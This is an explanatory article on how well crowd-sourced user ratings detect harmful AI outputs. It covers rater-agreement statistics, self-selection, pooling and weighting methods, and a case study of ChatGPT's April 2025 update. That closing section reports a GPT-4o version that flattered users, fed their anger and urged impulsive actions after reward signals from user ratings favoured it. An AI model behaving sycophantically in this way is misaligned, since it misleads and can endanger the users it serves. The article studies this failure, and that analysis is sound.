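# How Reliable Crowd-Sourced User Ratings Are for Detecting Harmful AI Outputs

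## What user ratings are and how their reliability is measured

Crowd-sourced user ratings are judgements that people give on an AI system's outputs while using it, most often by pressing a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under an answer. Companies use them to compare versions of a model, and sometimes to train the next one. Companies have also hoped to learn about harmful outputs from them. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) report in *Constraining Participation* that when OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022, it asked users for feedback on harmful outputs and ran a contest that offered winners $500 in credits for feedback on real-world risks.

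User ratings are appealing because no testing team can read millions of conversations, while users read almost every answer they ask for. If users mark the bad answers and the company pools the marks, harmful outputs should stand out. But this depends on users noticing the harm and then bothering to rate the answer, and they may not do either.

### Who judges, and what they can see

A *user rating* comes from the person who asked the question. Nobody tells that person what a thumbs-down means, so it can stand for a wrong, rude or slow answer, or for a refusal. Only the user knows why they asked, what they already tried and what they will do with the answer. But they often don't know the correct answer, since that is usually why they asked.

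A *user report* is a message in which a user says that a particular output was harmful. Ratings and reports overlap in practice. BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta put on a public website in August 2022, followed each thumbs-down with a short menu of reasons, such as "off topic", "nonsensical" and "inappropriate". A user who picked "inappropriate" had in effect filed a very short report. A report gives much more information about harm than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down alone, but only users who already believe an output was harmful will file one.

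A *paid rating* comes from somebody recruited to judge outputs they did not ask for, usually by following written instructions. Paid raters range from crowdworkers, who do short tasks online for a fee, to doctors. They can apply a safety policy that no user has read, and they judge every output they are given, including the dull ones. However, they see only text and have to guess about the person who asked the question. In the Meta paper *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that the judgements of trained annotators may not reflect what everyday users care about. Users' judgements may likewise not reflect what trained annotators care about, so a finding about paid raters does not carry over to users without further evidence.

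*Automated checks* are software that labels outputs with no human involved, using either a classifier trained on labelled examples or a language model prompted to act as judge. BlenderBot 3 used a classifier to screen each reply and replace any it flagged as unsafe with a stock sentence. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) reports that classifier's F1, a score out of 100 that rewards catching unsafe messages and penalises false alarms. It scored between 80 and 94 on four public test sets and 51 on messages from the live website. The comparison is a bit unfair because the classifier had already screened the live messages, so every unsafe reply left in the data was one it had missed. After the researchers retrained it on labelled messages from the site, it scored 98 there. An automated check has the great advantage of covering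 every output, but its definition of "unsafe" has to come from somewhere, and the retrained classifier's came partly from crowdworkers.

### Reliability and validity

*Reliability* is how closely repeated judgements of the same output agree, whether they come from different people or from one person on different days. *Validity* is how well the judgements measure what they are supposed to measure, here whether the output is harmful.

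Reliability measures how consistently raters agree, which can differ from how well their ratings detect harm. Suppose a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a drug in a clear and friendly paragraph, and a hundred people without medical training rate it. If they all press thumbs-up, their ratings are perfectly reliable but wrong. Now suppose that each rater flags only 30% of harmful outputs, more or less at random, and just 1% of harmless ones. When one rater flags a harmful output, a second will miss it 70% of the time, so their reliability is poor. Yet each rater is still thirty times as likely to flag a harmful output as a harmless one, and pooling the ratings can strengthen that signal.

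The validity of ratings also depends on what they are used to measure. Han and colleagues checked several kinds of feedback on Meta's AI assistant against whether new users were still active in their second week. A first-day share of thumbs-up ten percentage points higher was associated with 5% better odds of staying, and the same rise in thumbs-down with 7% worse odds. Heart reactions had the strongest association, with 8% better odds. The researchers then trained a model to predict hearts, and across ten versions of the assistant, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the rate of hearts from live users. This is decent evidence that ratings measure whether people like the product, and that they do so consistently in aggregate. It is not evidence that ratings detect harm, and what users like can conflict with preventing harm. Han and colleagues noticed that their predictor sometimes gave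 proper refusals lower scores, because users seldom reward an assistant for saying no.

The same gap appears even in programming, where an answer is often objectively right or wrong. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied a coding assistant inside Google and warned that a developer may be annoyed by a correct answer they do not understand, or pleased with a plausible one that is subtly wrong.

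### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of reliability is percent agreement, the share of outputs on which two raters give the same verdict:

$$P_o = \frac{\text{both flag} + \text{neither flags}}{\text{all outputs}}$$

Percent agreement overstates reliability when harmful outputs are rare. If two raters review the same 1,000 outputs and each flags 20 as harmful, with only 5 flags in common, they still agree on 97% of the outputs.

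| | B flags | B does not flag | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A flags | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| A does not flag | 15 | 965 | 980 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

They agree on 5 + 965 = 970 outputs, so percent agreement is 97%. Two people who each flagged 20 outputs at random would agree almost as often. Both would flag a given output with probability 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, and both would pass it with probability 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.9604, so the agreement expected by chance, $P_e$, is 96.08%.

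Cohen's kappa subtracts that chance agreement and rescales what is left, so that 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e} = \frac{0.97 - 0.9608}{1 - 0.9608} \approx 0.23$$

The low figure matches what the table shows on inspection. At least one rater flagged 35 outputs, and they agreed on 5 of those.

Kappa depends heavily on how often the raters flag. Suppose instead that A and B each flag 200 outputs, 185 of them the same. Each rater again has 15 flags that the other didn't give, so percent agreement is again 97%. But chance agreement is now only 68%, and kappa is about 0.91. A bare percentage is therefore close to useless for rare harms, and it is risky to compare kappas from two datasets if harm is more common in one than in the other.

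Other statistics extend the idea:

- *Fleiss's kappa* handles more than two raters, who need not be the same people for every output, so long as each output gets the same number of ratings. It counts agreeing pairs: if two of three raters flag an output, one pair in three agrees.
- *Krippendorff's alpha* is one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It copes with missing ratings and with graded scales, where it can treat 1 against 5 as a worse clash than 4 against 5.
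- The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) is for numerical scores. Roughly, it is the share of all the variation in scores that comes from differences between the outputs, as opposed to differences between the raters and noise. It comes in several versions, which can give different values on the same data.

In a study by Nam and colleagues, two of the researchers independently labelled samples of developers' follow-up messages as positive, negative or neutral in tone. Their kappa was 0.72, which is high for this kind of judgement. So people can tell fairly reliably whether a user sounds pleased, but these labels don't measure whether the code was any good.

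Researchers cannot compute any of these statistics for ordinary user ratings, because each answer in a chat product normally has only one reader and so no second rating to compare. Instead, they show the rated answers to paid raters, but this compares different populations doing different tasks.

Meta's researchers twice compared users' ratings of BlenderBot 3 with crowdworkers' judgments, with different results. In the first comparison, reported in *BlenderBot 3* (2022), crowdworkers agreed with 70% of users' likes and 79% of their dislikes for a smaller version of the bot. In the second, Xu and colleagues had three crowdworkers judge each message and took the majority view. The crowdworkers called 90% of the liked messages good, but only about half of the disliked messages bad. The figure for disliked messages weights each reason for disliking by how often users picked it. In the second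 comparison, likes look much more trustworthy than dislikes.

That impression again comes mostly from chance agreement. The crowdworkers also called 82.5% of the *unrated* messages good, and that share was only a little higher for liked messages. The share they called bad rose from 17.5% for unrated messages to about 51% for disliked ones. In that dataset, dislikes were therefore far more informative than likes, even though the crowdworkers agreed with them much less often.

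### From agreement to detection

Agreement between raters matters here only if it helps find harmful outputs. The more important measures are the *detection rate*, the share of harmful outputs that a check flags, and the *false-alarm rate*, the share of harmless outputs that it flags. Calculating either rate requires a *reference label* for each output, which is the answer counted as correct when scoring the judgements.

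Kappa and alpha are calculated without a reference label, so they don't measure how well raters detect harmful outputs. For example, 20 of the 1,000 outputs rated by the two raters with a kappa of 0.23 might be harmful. If those were the 20 that A flagged, A would have a detection rate of 100%, and B, who shared 5 of A's flags, would have 25%. If all 20 were among the 965 outputs that neither rater flagged, both would have a detection rate of zero. The table, and hence kappa, would be the same in both cases. Flags can also be useful when kappa is low. The raters described earlier, who catch 30% of harmful outputs and flag 1% of harmless ones, would have a kappa of about 0.07 with each other if 1% of outputs were harmful and their errors were independent.

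The third number is the *base rate*, the share of all outputs that are harmful. When it is low, even a good check produces mostly false alarms. If one output in a thousand is harmful, a check with a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1% will flag 900 of the 1,000 harmful outputs in a million, but also 9,990 harmless ones, so only about one flag in twelve will be correct.

The BlenderBot 3 data allow a rough estimate of users' detection rate, if "inappropriate" loosely stands in for "harmful". Users marked about 0.10% of the bot's messages as inappropriate, while crowdworkers who judged a sample put the share at 1.1%. With the crowdworkers' majority judgment as the reference label, 54% of the user-flagged messages were bad. Even if inappropriateness was the reason in every case, users correctly flagged only about 0.055% of all messages, which gives a detection rate of at most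 5%. This estimate leaves out users who disliked an inappropriate message but chose another reason from the menu. The false-alarm rate was also very low, at about 0.1% or less, yet crowdworkers called 46% of the flagged messages good, which is an example of the base-rate effect.

### Where reference labels come from

All of this assumes, for no particular reason, that the crowdworkers were right. A reference label is sometimes a fact, such as that a dose exceeds the safe maximum or that code fails its test. Often it is the verdict of an expert or of trained raters who follow a company's written policy. Sometimes, as with BlenderBot 3, it is the majority vote of paid raters. If the question is whether ordinary people can recognise harm, using that vote means checking ordinary people's judgments against those of other ordinary people.

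Replacing users with experts may not make ratings reliable, because experts may also disagree with each other. For *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) wrote 90 mental-health prompts like those a troubled user might send and collected answers from four models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet. Three certified psychiatrists scored all 360 answers on eight factors, using the same instructions and scoring guide. Their ICCs ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, below the 0.40 that researchers commonly treat as the minimum. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where agreement is most needed, and least about attention-deficit disorder. On one factor, Krippendorff's alpha was −0.203, which means the psychiatrists disagreed more than they would have by chance.

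The psychiatrists leaned in consistent directions, with gaps between them of up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale, so their disagreement does not look like carelessness that more careful instructions might fix. Interviews with them showed three approaches: putting safety first, giving priority to keeping the person engaged, and giving weight to cultural background. Jafari and colleagues conclude that averaging such scores produces an arithmetic compromise that erases the clinical reasoning behind each one.

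Three psychiatrists are too few to show how far psychiatrists in general would agree. An ICC also falls when the rated items differ little, and answers from four recent models may well have been similar. But a gap of 1.69 points on a five-point scale is large. The result is also consistent with earlier findings in psychiatry. Jafari and colleagues cite field trials of the American psychiatric manual, DSM-5, in which clinicians assessed actual patients and kappa ranged from 0.20 to 0.78 depending on the diagnosis.

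A detection rate is only as reliable as the reference label behind it. If a study scores users against a known fact, a 40% detection rate means that users caught 40% of the harmful outputs. But when the reference is one psychiatrist's opinion of a conversation about self-harm, another psychiatrist might have produced quite a different rate from the same ratings.

### Who presses the button

The raters discussed so far judged every output they were shown. But most users never rate outputs, and those who do choose when to rate. Statisticians call this self-selection.

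Studies find that users rarely rate AI responses. Nam and colleagues followed 372 regular users of Google's internal coding assistant for nine weeks in the spring of 2025. The users gave a thumbs up or down on about 200 of roughly 36,000 conversation turns, or 0.6%. Han and colleagues report that about 0.1% of messages on Meta's assistant got a heart. *UXBench* (2026) found 65 explicit dislikes in 40,000 sampled sessions with AI assistants. The same sample contained 199 cases of users complaining in words and more than 10,000 of users repeating themselves, so the absence of a dislike is little evidence that a user was satisfied.

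BlenderBot 3 is the outlier, with 31% of users rating something and at least one rating in 19% of conversations. It was a research demonstration whose purpose included collecting feedback, yet only about one bot message in 25 received a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The rate depends heavily on whether it counts users, conversations or messages. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) repeats a second-hand estimate that 1–3% of users give thumbs feedback.

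The small sample of users who give feedback does not appear to be random, which matters more than its size. Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023 and found that daily users were somewhat more likely than others to give thumbs ratings. Among the 78 who had never used any of the feedback features, the most common reason was not knowing about them. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026) reports that hard-to-find buttons are still a common problem. Among the 152 who had written comments to OpenAI, most wanted to improve the product or report a bug, and social or ethical concern about an output was the least common of the listed motives. The respondents came from AI forums and a paid survey panel within months of ChatGPT's launch, so the percentages do not describe users today, but they suggest that a company can ask for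 reports of harm and mostly receive reports of malfunction.

Ratings also vary by topic. Han and colleagues found that hearts clustered in companionship chats, recommendations and personal writing, and that users often gave one as a way of saying goodbye. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) cites response rates that differ between topics by a factor of 10 to 30. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company has 10,000 companionship chats and 10,000 medical conversations. Users rate 5% of the companionship chats, and 95% of those ratings are positive. They rate 0.25% of the medical conversations, and 60% of those ratings are positive. The company receives 525 ratings, 490 of them positive, for an approval rate of 93%. If every conversation had been rated, with the same split within each topic, the rate would have been 77.5% and the medical problem would have been easy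 to see.

The people who see the most harmful outputs may be the least inclined to flag them, because someone trying to make a chatbot say something vile is unlikely to report it when it does. In the BlenderBot 3 data, Xu and colleagues separated out conversations in which the safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of the messages, many of them with users who were goading the bot. Crowdworkers found 2.4% of the bot's messages inappropriate in those conversations, against 0.59% in the rest. Although inappropriate messages were about four times as common, users flagged nearly the same share of the bot's messages in both groups (0.104% and 0.099%).

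The mix of people who rate can also change from month to month. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked at feedback that users of Anthropic's assistant Claude submitted between late 2024 and late 2025. They saw a rise in conversations with the potential to distort a user's beliefs or take decisions away from the user. They decline to say why, in part because the people sending feedback may have changed.

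Statistical methods can correct some of this. If medical users rate one-twentieth as often as others, a company can give each of their ratings twenty times the weight. But such methods rely on assumptions about the accuracy of the ratings users do give. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* tests its method on simulated users who respond at different rates but reliably give the correct rating when they do, with correctness determined by whether GPT-4 scored the answer at least 7 out of 10. Assuming that users rate correctly may be reasonable when an answer is off topic. For the friendly paragraph containing a dangerous dose, reweighting would give a more accurate estimate of how many people liked it, but would not show whether it was harmful.

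## What adding more raters can and cannot fix

Another way to deal with unreliable ratings is to collect more of them, so that careful raters outvote careless ones. This tends to cancel out errors that raters make independently, but it doesn't correct a mistake that most of them share, however many raters are added.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The mathematical case for large crowds goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who in 1785 analysed majority votes between two verdicts, one of them correct. He made two assumptions. Each voter is right with the same probability *p*, which is more than half, and voters err independently, so that one voter's mistake gives no information about anybody else's. Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is right rises with the (odd) number of voters and approaches certainty. For 101 voters it is

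$$P(\text{majority right}) = \sum_{k=51}^{101} \binom{101}{k} p^k (1-p)^{101-k}$$

If each of 101 independent raters is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If each is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only about 2% of the time. Adding raters therefore makes the majority less accurate when each rater is wrong more often than right.

An average accuracy of 60% can also hide a serious problem. Suppose, with invented figures, that raters are right 65% of the time on nine-tenths of outputs and 15% of the time on the remaining tenth, which are harmful but look helpful. Each rater is right 60% of the time overall. But a majority vote of 101 raters is right only about 90% of the time, and it gets nearly all the harmful outputs wrong. Adding raters doesn't help, because the majority is already right on nearly all the easy outputs.

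The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives a general version of this result. If voters are more often competent than not, but some circumstances mislead them, adding voters makes the majority more reliable only up to a limit below 100%. That limit is the probability that the circumstances favour the truth, plus half the probability that they favour neither side.

Condorcet's second condition looks easier to meet in harm detection than it is. If one output in a thousand is harmful, a rater who never flags anything is right 99.9% of the time. To meet the condition in a useful sense, raters must be right more than half the time *when the output is harmful*, and overall accuracy gives almost no information about whether they are.

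### When raters share their mistakes

Raters' votes usually aren't independent either, even if the raters never speak to each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that common causes are enough to correlate votes: shared evidence, shared concepts, or conditions such as noise and heat that impair everyone's judgement. For example, people rating a chatbot's medical advice all read the same confident paragraph, and most of them lack medical training.

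The cost of this is easy to calculate in a simple case. Let each rater's error have variance $\sigma^2$, and let every pair of raters have errors that correlate at $\rho$. The variance of the average error of *n* raters is then

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\bigl[1+(n-1)\rho\bigr]$$

Independent raters would give $\sigma^2/n$, so the crowd is as precise as a smaller number of independent raters:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

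This correction comes from Leslie Kish's work on survey sampling in the 1960s. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) applies it to teams of AI models and shows that with a constant correlation $\rho$, the effective number cannot exceed $1/\rho$, however many members join.

| Raters | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
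| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 3.3 |

Even at a correlation of 0.1 between raters, 1,000 raters provide only about as much information as 10 independent ones. The last 900 add less information than one independent rater would. Clemen and Winkler reached the same general conclusion about any set of dependent information sources in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985).

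Researchers have recently measured such correlations among automated judges, which can all label the same items cheaply. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge 1,000 sentence pairs, deciding whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The reference label was the majority view of 100 human annotators. The judges' errors correlated at 0.39 on average, so the nine were worth 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected from independent judges. Unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, while Condorcet's assumptions would predict 99.99%.

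Kohli also calculated an effective number of between 4.0 and 5.8 for the human annotators across three datasets. Their errors were less correlated than the models' but far from independent. These were paid raters working on a language task, so the correlation for ordinary users could be higher or lower than the illustrative 0.1 in the example above.

The effective number of raters also doesn't account for a panel's overall bias. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) splits a panel's error into how much its average judgement fluctuates around the reference from item to item and how far it is from the reference overall. Correlation between raters affects the fluctuation. Even if the raters' fluctuations were uncorrelated, the panel could still be too lenient towards every item, and adding raters would then give a very precise estimate of the wrong value.

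### A harm that few raters can see

An invented example shows how these problems affect detection. Suppose that 5% of raters can recognise a certain harm, perhaps because they are nurses, and flag it 90% of the time. Everyone else presses thumbs-down at a background rate of 2%, for reasons unrelated to the harm. All raters, nurses included, flag harmless outputs at the same 2%. The overall flag rate for a harmful output is then

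$$0.05 \times 0.90 + 0.95 \times 0.02 = 0.064$$

Only 6.4% of raters flag a harmful output, and 2% flag a harmless one, so a majority vote will label both "harmless". Adding raters makes that result more certain. This happens even though each rater is right about 98% of the time overall when one output in a thousand is harmful, which seems to meet Condorcet's condition that each voter be right more than half the time.

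The information is still there, though, since harmful outputs get more than three times as many flags. Suppose the company can pool 400 independent ratings of the same behaviour, such as one piece of dosing advice that the chatbot gives to many people. It should expect 25.6 flags if the behaviour is harmful and 8 if it is not. An alarm at 17 or more flags works fairly well. The exact binomial probabilities are:

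- A harmful behaviour gets 16 flags or fewer 2.6% of the time, so the detection rate is 97.4%.
- A harmless behaviour gets 17 flags or more 0.34% of the time, which is the false-alarm rate.

If one behaviour in a thousand is harmful, the check raises about 3,360 false alarms for every 974 real ones, so only 22% of its alarms are real. That may be good enough if people review each alarm before acting. Or the company can raise the threshold to 21 flags. This lowers the detection rate to 85%, but it also cuts false alarms to about 76 in a million, so 92% of alarms are real.

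| Rule for 400 ratings | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Share of alarms that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority (201 flags) | practically 0% | practically 0% | not useful |
| 17 flags | 97.4% | 0.34% | 22% |
| 21 flags | 85.2% | 0.008% | 92% |

So a crowd can detect a harm that 95% of its members cannot see, if the company compares the flag rate with the background rate instead of looking for a majority. This is the best argument for pooling ratings, but it is fragile, partly because users also flag harmless behaviour that annoys them. If they flag a polite refusal 4% of the time instead of 2%, it has about a 43% chance of reaching 17 flags. Correlated flags also make the method less reliable. If flags on the same behaviour correlate at only 0.01, perhaps because many raters read the same angry post about it, the 400 ratings carry about as much information as 80 independent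 ones, and the number of flags varies more than twice as much by chance.

The example works much less well for a private conversation that only one person sees. Before any rating, the probability that the output is harmful is 0.1%. After one flag it is

$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.064}{0.001 \times 0.064 + 0.999 \times 0.02} \approx 0.0032$$

That is about 0.3%, so the company would have to read more than 300 flagged conversations to find one harmful output. Even if it knew the user was one of the nurses, the flag would raise the probability only to about 4%. A missing flag is even less informative, lowering the probability from 0.1% to 0.096%. Pooling ratings can help only if the company can first work out which private conversations contain the same behaviour, and it can't do that from thumbs alone.

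Now suppose that users like a harmful output. For example, the chatbot praises a reckless plan, and only 1% of users flag it, compared with 2% for harmless outputs. The 400 ratings would then contain about 4 flags, and the chance of reaching 17 would be less than one in a million.

More ratings make this worse. Suppose an analyst starts from the same 0.1% and assumes, as before, that users flag harmful outputs 6.4% of the time. After one flag in 100 ratings, the analyst would put the probability of harm at about 1 in 29,000. After four flags in 400 ratings, the same rate, the estimate would fall to about 1 in 760 million. The calculation is correct, but the assumption about how people react to harm is wrong, and the analyst could not discover that by collecting more ratings. The analyst also could not simply treat low flag rates as suspicious, because users seldom flag excellent answers either.

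### Weighting raters by their accuracy

If the company knew which raters were the nurses, it could give their flags much more weight. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presents the standard method for estimating each rater's error rates without knowing the right answers, originally for studying errors in patients' medical records. The model treats the true label of each item as hidden and describes each rater by a *confusion matrix*, which lists how often the rater gives each answer for each true label. With only two labels, the matrix reduces to the rater's detection rate $d_j$ and false-alarm rate $f_j$.

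The method has a circular problem to solve. Estimating a rater's accuracy requires the true labels, while estimating the true labels requires the raters' accuracy. It starts with a guess and alternates between the two:

1. Give each output *i* a starting probability of harm $q_i$, such as the share of its raters who flagged it.
2. Treat those probabilities as if they were partial labels. Rater *j*'s detection rate is the sum of $q_i$ over the outputs that *j* flagged, divided by the sum over all the outputs that *j* rated. The false-alarm rate is the same calculation with $1-q_i$. The base rate $\pi$ is the average of $q_i$.
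3. Recalculate each output's probability of harm from the new rates, using Bayes' rule:

$$\frac{q_i}{1-q_i} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \prod_{j\ \text{flags}} \frac{d_j}{f_j} \prod_{j\ \text{passes}} \frac{1-d_j}{1-f_j}$$

4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Weighting raters by their estimated accuracy can reverse a majority vote. In another invented example, 10% of outputs are harmful and three people rate each one. The method estimates that Ann catches 90% of harmful outputs and flags 5% of harmless ones, while Ben and Carl each catch 30% and flag 10%. If only Ann flags an output, the odds of harm are (1/9) × 18 × (7/9) × (7/9), or about 1.21, which is a probability of 55%, but a majority vote would label the output harmless. If Ben and Carl flag it and Ann doesn't, a majority vote would label it harmful, even though the probability of harm is under 10%.

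The model can find the nurses in the earlier example if the same identifiable people rate many of the same outputs, because the nurses will repeatedly flag the same ones. Ordinary user ratings rarely overlap like this, since usually only one person reads each answer, so the method is much better suited to paid raters.

Estimating raters' accuracy from their agreement relies on the assumption, which may be false, that their errors are independent once the true label is fixed. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls this "a simplified version of reality", while noting that the model has proved very useful. If most raters share a taste or a blind spot, the algorithm treats their agreement as evidence of accuracy. It divides the outputs in whatever way best explains who agrees with whom, which may separate pleasant answers from unpleasant ones rather than harmful from harmless.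 A rater who flags dangerous flattery would then get a low accuracy score for disagreeing with everyone else, and the algorithm would give that rater's judgments less weight.

Kohli tested this remedy on the nine automated judges. On the main dataset, the panel's accuracy was 22 percentage points below what independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have achieved. Across four datasets, Dawid–Skene and accuracy-weighted voting closed at most 11% of such gaps, even when they had access to the correct answers, because reweighting can't add information the judges lack.

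The original model gives a rater the same detection rate on blatant and subtle harms. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) extends it by adding a difficulty term for each item. Starting from labels that somebody has checked protects more directly against learning the wrong division. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used 400 human-checked labels to set the starting values for two AI classifiers. For harmful outputs, however, this requires experts who can recognise the harm, and part of the reason for using a crowd was to reduce the need for them.

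### Asking raters what others will say

In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) ask each person for an answer and a prediction of how other people will answer. They then choose the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that is more popular than people predicted. This avoids having to estimate who is knowledgeable.

One example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because it is a large and famous city, and they expect nearly everyone to agree. The minority who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but they also expect to be outnumbered. The average predicted vote for "yes" is therefore very high, and the actual vote is lower. This makes "no", the correct answer, "surprisingly popular", meaning that more people chose it than predicted. Weighting votes by confidence would not have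 worked, since the two groups were about equally confident.

The rule relies on people's predictions falling between the votes that each possible answer would produce. Suppose 60% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were not the capital, and 90% would if it were. People who know these figures but are unsure whether Philadelphia is the capital will predict a yes vote between 60% and 90%. The actual vote is 60%, below the predictions, so Philadelphia is not the capital.

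The surprisingly popular rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting across 490 questions on state capitals, general knowledge, dermatologists' judgements of skin lesions and the prices of artworks. The art results show how pooling can make a shared bias worse. For a work priced at $100,000, the average art professional had a 30% chance of correctly placing it above $30,000, but the majority of professionals was right only 10% of the time. The rule reduced the share of votes needed for an "expensive" verdict from 50% to about 25%. Lowering the alarm threshold from 201 flags to 17 works the same way.

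The rule did less well with the only group recruited through Amazon's crowdwork site. It reduced errors by 14% on the general knowledge questions that group answered, compared with 48% on state capitals. The crowdworkers' average predictions were mostly close to an even split, so they provided little useful information for the rule.

Rare harms are a harder test than any of these. In the example with the nurses, a well-informed rater who can't see the harm would predict a flag rate barely above 2%, because harmful outputs are so rare. A harmful behaviour with 6.4% flags would correctly count as surprisingly popular. But a harmless behaviour also exceeds a 2% prediction whenever it gets 9 or more flags out of 400, which happens 41% of the time. The proof by Prelec and colleagues assumes an infinite number of respondents, and here even a few thousand would be too few. Poor predictions cause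 the opposite error, missing a real harm. If one rater in ten guesses 50%, the average prediction rises to about 7% and the harmful behaviour no longer looks surprising.

The rule cannot detect harm that users like, because it needs "harmful" to get more votes when the output is harmful than when it isn't. Prelec and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is limited by what respondents know, and that the best-supported answer may be wrong if the available evidence is misleading. They also warn that someone could manipulate the result by submitting a dishonest prediction, and suggest payments that reward honesty. That might work in a paid study, but chatbot users seem unlikely to fill in a prediction after each answer.

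### Conditions for pooled ratings to work

These results, together with the option of giving extra weight to agreement between raters who usually disagree, suggest six conditions for the cases to test:

- Raters flag harmful outputs more often than harmless ones. If they prefer the harmful ones, additional ratings strengthen the wrong verdict.
- Some of the people who actually rate can recognise the harm. Nurses who never press the button don't contribute to the 6.4%.
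- Many ratings concern the same behaviour, and the company can tell that they do.
- The company compares flags with the usual rate for similar harmless outputs. A majority vote or an overall approval score would hide a small but informative minority.
- Raters' mistakes have different causes, or the company has enough independently checked labels to discover the mistakes they share.
- False alarms are rare enough, given the base rate, for somebody to investigate every alarm.

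## ChatGPT's April 2025 update: good ratings for a harmful change

Pooled ratings can reveal harm only if people rate harmful outputs worse than harmless ones. In April 2025, ChatGPT's users seem to have done roughly the opposite. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it much more *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Users in a small trial had liked the update before its release, but OpenAI withdrew it within days of releasing it.

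OpenAI gave its fullest explanation on 2 May, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company wrote that the update flattered users, encouraged their doubts and anger, and urged them towards impulsive actions, which raised concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) adds details from The New York Times's interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

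### How ratings entered the training

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For each update, the company's engineers test many small changes to the training process separately, then combine them into a single model and evaluate it. Part of the training is *reinforcement learning*, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, a set of *reward signals* scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals cover things such as whether a response is correct, safe and liked by users, and their relative weights shape the model's behavior.

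The April update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed the training data and memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

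An invented example shows how changes that are harmless alone can do this together. Suppose the total reward is a weighted average of the main signal and any new ones, with *w* as the combined weight of the new ones:

$$R = (1-w)\,R_{\text{main}} + w\,R_{\text{new}}$$

A candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on the new ones. A flattering answer scores 0.7 and 0.9. The candid answer gets the higher reward as long as the combined weight of the new signals, *w*, is below 20%. If engineers test one new signal with a weight of 12%, the candid answer wins by 0.764 to 0.724. A second signal with the same scores and weight would also pass if they tested it alone. With both, *w* is 24% and the flattering answer wins by 0.748 to 0.728.

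OpenAI called its explanation of what went wrong an "early assessment" and wrote only that each change "may have played a part". It published neither the reward weights nor a comparison of the model with and without the thumbs signal, so outsiders cannot tell how much the ratings contributed. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams reviewed the update and found that they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. But this report appears to describe the same internal investigation, so it adds little independent support.

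It is also unclear whether the April update was the first time OpenAI used thumbs data in training. Willison (2025), in a blog commentary also called *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, was surprised that OpenAI had collected the data for years but apparently not used it this way before. However, in a shorter post earlier that week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI described thumbs feedback as one of the signals it uses to shape its models' behaviour in general. The April update may instead have used the ratings in a new way or given them more weight.

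### What each check found

OpenAI ran four kinds of checks on candidate models before launch. One was an *A/B test*, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their behaviour with that of users on the old one.

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Offline evaluations, run on fixed test sets | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
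| Safety evaluations | Mostly misuse by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | Among the best of the candidate versions |
| Expert spot checks | How the model felt to staff who knew its behaviour guidelines well | Some testers felt it was slightly off |
| A/B test | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage | Users liked it and were more likely to return daily |

No test in the launch review measured sycophancy. The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly tested for harm caused by malicious users, but a sycophantic model can harm its own user, who usually has no bad intentions.

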